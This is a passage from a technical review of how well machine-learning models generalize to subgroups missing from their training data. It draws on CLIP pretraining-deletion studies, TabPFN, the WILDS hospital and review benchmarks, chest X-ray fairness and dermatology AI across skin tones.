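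Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with two CLIP backbones, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, and again found linear probing better than full fine-tuning on the new animals. The overlap remains, because CLIP's training set of hundreds of millions of captioned web images almost certainly includes gorillas labelled "gorilla".

For a developer who wants to recognize gorillas, a backbone that has already seen them is a good remedy. Whether the backbone has seen a group matters more when predicting performance on groups that are rare on the web, such as images from one hospital's new scanner. Training from scratch, as Yang and colleagues did for Living17, keeps the group unseen but also removes any general benefit of pretraining. To measure that benefit separately, a researcher has to remove the group from the pretraining data and retrain the backbone.

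Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues came close to testing a pretrained model on unseen subgroups in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They combined about 200 million captioned images from LAION, a public web collection, with the ImageNet training set. About 3% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images had near duplicates in the full LAION collection, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. Accuracy was 35% on test sketches with no similar image in LAION and 69% on those with near duplicates.

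For each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This made LAION no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

| Pretraining data | Images removed (millions) | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
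| LAION and ImageNet | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the close matches lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. The smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the drop, since halving LAION from 400 to 200 million images had lowered accuracy by less than one point. Networks trained on ImageNet alone would score only about 14% on the sketches if they had the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. The close matches therefore explain roughly a seventh of CLIP's advantage over them on sketches.

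Most of the advantage remains, but this does not test the model on an unseen group, because the data still included sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that removing a whole style would require a nearly perfect detector and a decision about what counts as a sketch. A photograph of a tattoo, or of a mug with a drawing on it, would be a borderline case.

### Removing a style from CLIP's pretraining

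With a smaller collection, researchers can control exactly which images a model is trained on. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on captioned images, nearly all natural photographs, and added chosen parts of DomainNet, which depicts the same classes of object in clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. The photographs covered every class. Every test used sketches of the same set of classes, and the models had to choose among all the DomainNet classes.

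| Sketches in the pretraining data | Other non-photographic styles included? | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other classes among the possible answers | No | 19.2 |
| Sketches of objects not among the possible answers | No | 27.1 |
| None | Yes | 30.1 |
| Sketches of other classes among the possible answers | Yes | 28.1 |
| Sketches of objects not among the possible answers | Yes | 36.9 |
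| Sketches of all classes | Yes | 44.3 |

A model that had never seen a sketch improved from 19.5% to 30.1% when its pretraining included other styles, such as paintings and clipart. Variety in pretraining therefore helps with a style that is new to the whole model, not just to its fine-tuning data. The model still scored 14 points below one that had seen sketches of every class. For clipart, the corresponding scores were 27.4% and 36.6%.

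The table also compares an unseen value with an unseen combination. Sketch is an unseen value when the pretraining data contain no sketches. A sketch of a dog is an unseen combination when the data include sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Accuracy was slightly lower with some sketches in the data (28.1%) than with none (30.1%), although in theory the combination should be easier, because the model can learn from the cats how sketching changes an image. For clipart, the two scores were practically equal, at 27.6% and 27.4%.

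Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a limited set of classes, a model can learn that sketches always belong to those classes, which makes it more likely to label a sketch of a dog as "cat". A model can learn to associate water with waterbirds in the same way when its training data contain no landbirds over water. To test this, they replaced the sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of objects that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, closing more than half of the gap to the model that had seen everything. The replacement sketches come from a different collection, which may account for part of the rise. Still, the result fits the argument that a missing combination does harm through the correlation it leaves in the training data, and it shows that this can happen during pretraining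 too.

Quick drawings were an exception, since models failed on them even when the training data included every other style. CLIP generalized better when its intermediate layers represented different styles in similar ways, and quick drawings shared few features in these layers with the other images.

These models are far smaller than those in use, and most of their captions for drawings came from simple templates. But the main pattern held with two larger photograph collections, other types of network and a different training objective. Kempf and colleagues report that in a later, larger-scale test by Mayilvahanan and others, removing all non-natural images from CLIP's training data lowered its generalization to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP's success with unusual styles seems to depend on having trained on unusual styles, though not necessarily the same ones.

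### Current models and tables of data

Such deletion experiments are difficult to run on the largest current models, because retraining them is very expensive and outsiders often don't know what is in their training data. An alternative is to create test images that are unlikely to exist anywhere else. Bader and colleagues did this with images of altered birds, and the best CLIP-type model identified the new feature about half as often as people did. The models they tested are now old or small by the standards of late 2026, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how the newest vision-language models would perform.

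Tabular data, such as patient records, allow a cleaner test. TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, was pretrained on synthetic datasets, so it cannot have seen the real subgroup of interest during pretraining. It also needs no fine-tuning. The user supplies labelled rows as context, and the model divides its attention among them to predict the label of a new row. The probability of each class is the total share of attention given to rows with that label.

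*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, from October 2026, tested the current version, TabPFN-3, on simulated data with four groups. When two of the groups made up 90% of the labelled rows, accuracy averaged about 66% over the groups but was about 31% on the worst one. For a typical row from a common group, 97% of the attention went to rows from its own group, compared with 23% for a typical row from a rare group, whose prediction therefore depended mostly on rows from other groups.

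The researchers then adjusted 8,320 of the model's parameters, about 0.016% of the total, to change how it distributes attention. This raised the share that a typical rare row gives to its own group from 23% to 56%, and worst-group accuracy also improved. The remedy depends on the groups in this study being rare rather than absent. If a group has no labelled rows, its share of the attention is zero under any adjustment, and every prediction has to come from the labels of other groups. For example, a record describing a landbird over water might give 70% of its attention to waterbirds over water and 30% to landbirds on land, so the model would assign a 70% probability to waterbird. To get the right answer without examples from the missing group, a model would have to recognize that the landbirds on land are the more relevant comparison.

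## Evidence from hospitals, skin disease and product reviews

When a hospital installs a tumour detector built elsewhere, the detector receives images from a scanner, a laboratory and patients that were all missing from its training data. Studies of such cases measure a drop in performance that users face in practice, rather than one created by removing groups for an experiment. But a new hospital differs from the old ones in many ways at once, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the gap in the training data. New hospitals and reviewers are usually absent from the training data, while patients of a given sex or skin tone are more often just rare.

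### A tumour detector at a new hospital

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset used in several of the earlier experiments, consists of 50 slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. In the *WILDS* version, a network predicts whether the centre of a small square of tissue contains tumour. The training set has 302,436 squares from three hospitals. The validation squares come from the fourth hospital, and the test squares come from the fifth, whose slides looked least like the others. Half the squares in each set contain tumour. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

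| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |

ERM's accuracy fell by 8 points at one new hospital and 23 at the other, so the size of the drop depends on the hospital. The fourth hospital's scores are slightly inflated because the researchers stopped training where accuracy on its images was highest. None of the three methods that use hospital labels did better than ERM at the fifth hospital. Accuracy there also varied far more between runs than at the fourth hospital, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. A developer could not have used the validation results to identify the networks that did well at the fifth hospital.

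The researchers then moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set. ERM's accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, closing about half the gap with its accuracy at the training hospitals. A slide holds thousands of squares, but it is little material for a hospital to provide. The quick recovery resembles the results of putting small groups back into Waterbirds and CelebA.

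Later methods did better without using any slides from the fifth hospital. Varying the tissue dyes or the image style, as in the augmentation experiments, raised accuracy above 90%, so the failure of group DRO, IRM and CORAL did not mean the problem was unsolvable. *WILDS* ranks such colour-based methods separately from general-purpose ones. All these scores come from ten slides at one test hospital, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would perform at other hospitals.

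### Fairness corrections at a second site

Moving a model to a new site can also change which patients it serves worst. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a fairness correction made at one site still works at another. The team, which includes all four researchers behind SubpopBench, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any disease. They then tested the networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

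The fairness gap here is the difference between two groups of patients in how often the network misses disease. For enlarged hearts, standard networks had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and DANN, which removes information about the patient's group from the features, closed this gap on the Boston data with little loss of overall performance.

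The corrections did not reliably carry over to other sites. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, the researchers compared the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites. It was positive but below 0.5 in three more, and stronger in the remaining eight, reaching 0.98 for the combination of fluid around the lungs with age. Fairness in Boston can therefore be a good or a misleading guide to fairness elsewhere, and researchers can't tell which from the Boston data alone. Overall performance carried over much more consistently.

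The preprint of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), traces one such change. A network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 points. On the Boston X-rays the difference was 3.2 points. The change follows from

gap at new site = gap at old site + increase in women's error rate − increase in men's error rate

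The share of sick patients the network missed rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Women make up 41% of the Stanford data, so they were neither absent nor rare. The error rates for women and men at Stanford were already almost equal, so a method that equalized them there would have changed very little.

Yang and colleagues recommend choosing, from the networks with good overall performance, one whose features contain little information about a patient's age, race or sex. Across 42 combinations of site, diagnosis and attribute, this gave smaller gaps between patient groups at new sites than choosing the network that was fairest at the original site. DANN did best of the six training methods. The preprint reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, which a rank test on 42 cases can't produce. The researchers may have counted resampled versions of the same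 results as separate observations, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

The Boston data include no patients under 18, who make up 22% of the Vietnamese data. But the study compares only adults aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 to 100, so it gives no error rate for children.

### Skin disease on dark skin

Most public images for training skin cancer classifiers show light skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a test set of 656 images with a range of skin tones and diagnoses confirmed by pathologists. The paper measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random cancer a higher score than a random harmless lesion, which is 0.5 for guessing. Existing classifiers scored 29 to 40% lower on DDI than in their original tests, so a classifier that had scored 0.90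 would fall to between 0.54 and 0.64.

Daneshjou and colleagues found that both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop, and that robust training methods could not correct it without diverse training images. According to the 2026 review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, targeted fine-tuning did reduce the gap. Examples of the neglected group helped, as in the deletion experiments, although dark skin was scarce in the usual training collections, not necessarily absent.

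Skin tone alone probably doesn't account for a drop of this size. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, estimates that ROC-AUC is 0.07 lower on darker skin. For SkinGPT-4, a language model adapted to dermatology, *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin. Patient selection may also matter, since the lesions that pathologists diagnose are usually those that a doctor found suspicious enough to remove.

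In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) had enough data to examine the mix of diseases directly. Their model suggests diagnoses from photographs and medical history, and a case counts as correct if a panel's leading diagnosis is among the model's first three. The model scored 82.6% on held-out cases from its original sources. At 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area, it scored 73.6% on clinicians' photographs and 70.7% on patients' photographs. The new clinics had more infections, such as shingles, and less acne and eczema. When the researchers resampled the new cases to match the original mix of conditions, accuracy rose to 83.6% on clinicians' photographs and 79.1% on patients'. The mix of diseases can explain the whole drop for clinicians' photographs and about 70% of it for patients'.

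They then tried several remedies, using a fifth of the new cases for adaptation and the rest for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Change to the model | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| Recalibrated scores | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| Retrained on old cases in the new mix, then recalibrated | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Retrained with randomly chosen new cases | 74.2 | 77.1 |
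| Retrained with new cases, mainly of scarce conditions | 83.7 | 80.2 |
| Last layer retrained with the same selection | 84.8 | 83.4 |

Choosing new cases of scarce conditions outperformed choosing at random by nearly 10 points on clinicians' photographs. Retraining only the last layer was enough, so the backbone must already have had useful features for these conditions. Recalibration and the new mix also helped without adding new photographs to the training set. This was possible because most of the conditions were rare in training rather than absent.

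Rikhye and colleagues found no association between the model's errors and skin tone, which they recorded on the Fitzpatrick scale from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Only 63 patients had type V or VI, so an accuracy of 73% in that group would have a standard error of almost six percentage points. The study could easily have missed a real gap of ten points. The scale is also a doubtful choice because, as *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes, it was not designed as a general measure of skin tone.

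### Newer models on skin photographs

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate disease from skin tone using four fixed backbones, each with a new last layer for each task. On DDI, accuracy differed by 10 to 18 points between the best and worst skin-tone groups. The worst group was the lightest for a backbone trained on skin cancer and the darkest for DINOv3, which was trained on general images. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images. If three groups of 65 images all had a true accuracy of 70%, the best and worst would still typically differ by about 10 points by chance, so these results don't show whether there is a skin-tone gap.

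The researchers tested the effect of disease using SCIN, a collection of photographs that members of the public took of their own skin. Most show rashes, infections and other conditions unrelated to cancer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the classes. DermLIP is a model pretrained on a wide range of skin images and their descriptions.

| Backbone | Eight cancer-related classes | Seven SCIN categories | SCIN, ten labelled images per category |
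|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on skin cancer | 62 | 21 | 19 |
| DermLIP | 52 | 36 | 41 |
| DINOv3 | 47 | 31 | 32 |

The cancer backbone scored only 21%, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven categories, even though its new last layer had trained on labelled SCIN images. An image's nearest neighbours in the backbone's features were only slightly more likely than chance to show the same type of condition. In the BREEDS experiments, by contrast, a new last layer recovered most of the accuracy lost on new animals. The cancer backbone seems to lack the necessary features, so the remedy that Rikhye and colleagues found would not be enough.

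Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease matters more than skin tone. Their comparison only partly supports this, because the type of image changed along with the disease. The cancer collections contain close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, while SCIN has ordinary phone photographs. The two tasks also have different classes, so the drop from 62% to 21% does not measure the effect of new diseases alone.

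General-purpose models can now attempt to diagnose the same photographs without training on the task. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three inexpensive models with individual dermatologists on 78 SCIN cases. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gave the leading diagnosis of two other dermatologists 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a dermatologist. On a more lenient measure, which required only one diagnosis in common with either colleague, the model scored 68.4% and the dermatologists 74.4%. More expensive models may well do better. About 18 of the patients reported skin type V or VI, too few for a useful comparison by skin tone. It is also unclear which skin conditions or skin tones, if any, were missing from the models' training data.

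### Reviewers absent from training

Text is a simpler case, because a new reviewer doesn't involve a new scanner or laboratory. In the Amazon part of *WILDS*, a language model learned to predict star ratings from 245,502 product reviews by 1,252 customers. The test set has 75 reviews from each of 1,334 other customers. The main measure is accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile, so the model does worse for only a tenth of customers. The researchers ran a similar test on Yelp reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent.

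| Reviews | Average | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, familiar reviewers | 74.7 | 57.3 |
| Amazon, new reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Yelp, familiar reviewers | 70.9 | 56.0 |
| Yelp, new reviewers | 71.5 | 56.0 |

The benchmark's headline gap for Amazon is 18.1 points (71.9% versus 53.8%), measured between reviewers who are absent from the training data. The gap between reviewers who are in the training data is similar, at 17.4 points. Being absent from training lowers accuracy by only about 3.5 points for reviewers the model handles poorly, and on Yelp it doesn't lower accuracy at all. Yelp's training set has 11,856 reviewers, more than nine times as many as Amazon's, which may have helped the model learn from a wider range of writing.

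The model's accuracy varies too much between Amazon reviewers for the differences to be chance. If it were equally accurate for everyone, the 10th percentile would still be about 65%, because 75 reviews give only a rough estimate of the accuracy for each person. Some customers' ratings are hard to predict from what they write. One wrote that a pair of shoes faded very quickly, but gave them five stars. CORAL, IRM and group DRO can't supply information that a review doesn't contain, and all three scored between 52% and 54% at the 10th percentile, no better than standard training.

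### Separating absence from other differences

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 40% of the Boston X-rays showed no disease, compared with 10% of those from Stanford. Labels can also differ, as DDI's diagnoses rely on pathology while SCIN's are dermatologists' judgements from photographs. A lower score at a new site may therefore reflect harder cases or less reliable labels, and training on that site's images would not remove that part of the drop.

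A better comparison uses the same kind of test data and changes only whether the training data includes the group. *WILDS* reports this comparison for several datasets, with the following accuracies in percent.

| Test data | Group absent from training | Group included |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue from the fifth hospital | 71.0 | 82.9 |
| Wheat fields in new countries | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| Cells from new laboratory batches | 29.9 | 39.8 |
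| Amazon clothing reviews | 75.2 | 83.0 |
| Amazon pet-supply reviews | 76.8 | 78.8 |

In these cases, scores were between 2 and 14 points lower when the group was missing from the training data. For most other product categories, the drop was small or undetectable. A model trained on books, films, household goods and electronics even scored higher on beauty products (83.1%) than on the categories it had trained on (75.4%), apparently because beauty reviews are easier to rate.

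Such a comparison still doesn't identify the cause, because slides from the fifth hospital add its dyes, scanner and patients to the training data together. The experiment that varied only the dyes is more informative, because its large gain suggests that staining is a major cause. In dermatology, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024) used image collections that differed in diseases, patients and photography. To separate these effects, the researchers deliberately skewed their training data by sex, skin tone or age. The skewed data are somewhat less realistic than field data, but they make the results easier to interpret.

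Sometimes a model does worst on groups that are well represented in the data. *WILDS* describes a model that predicts whether a pedestrian stopped by the New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The model did worst for Black and Hispanic people, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training models specifically on these groups did not reduce the disparity. The researchers suggest that biased policing had made the data for these groups noisier.

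A gap in accuracy between two groups may also come from something else that differs between them. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the sexes in the training data did not help. Other researchers then found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which the model was using as signs of disease. When they balanced the test images for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

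These benchmarks also don't show how often a new site lowers performance, because the *WILDS* researchers chose datasets with large drops and left out others. In one of the tests they left out, a network had to recognize cars, pedestrians and traffic signs in street scenes. After training only on scenes from New York, it scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California.
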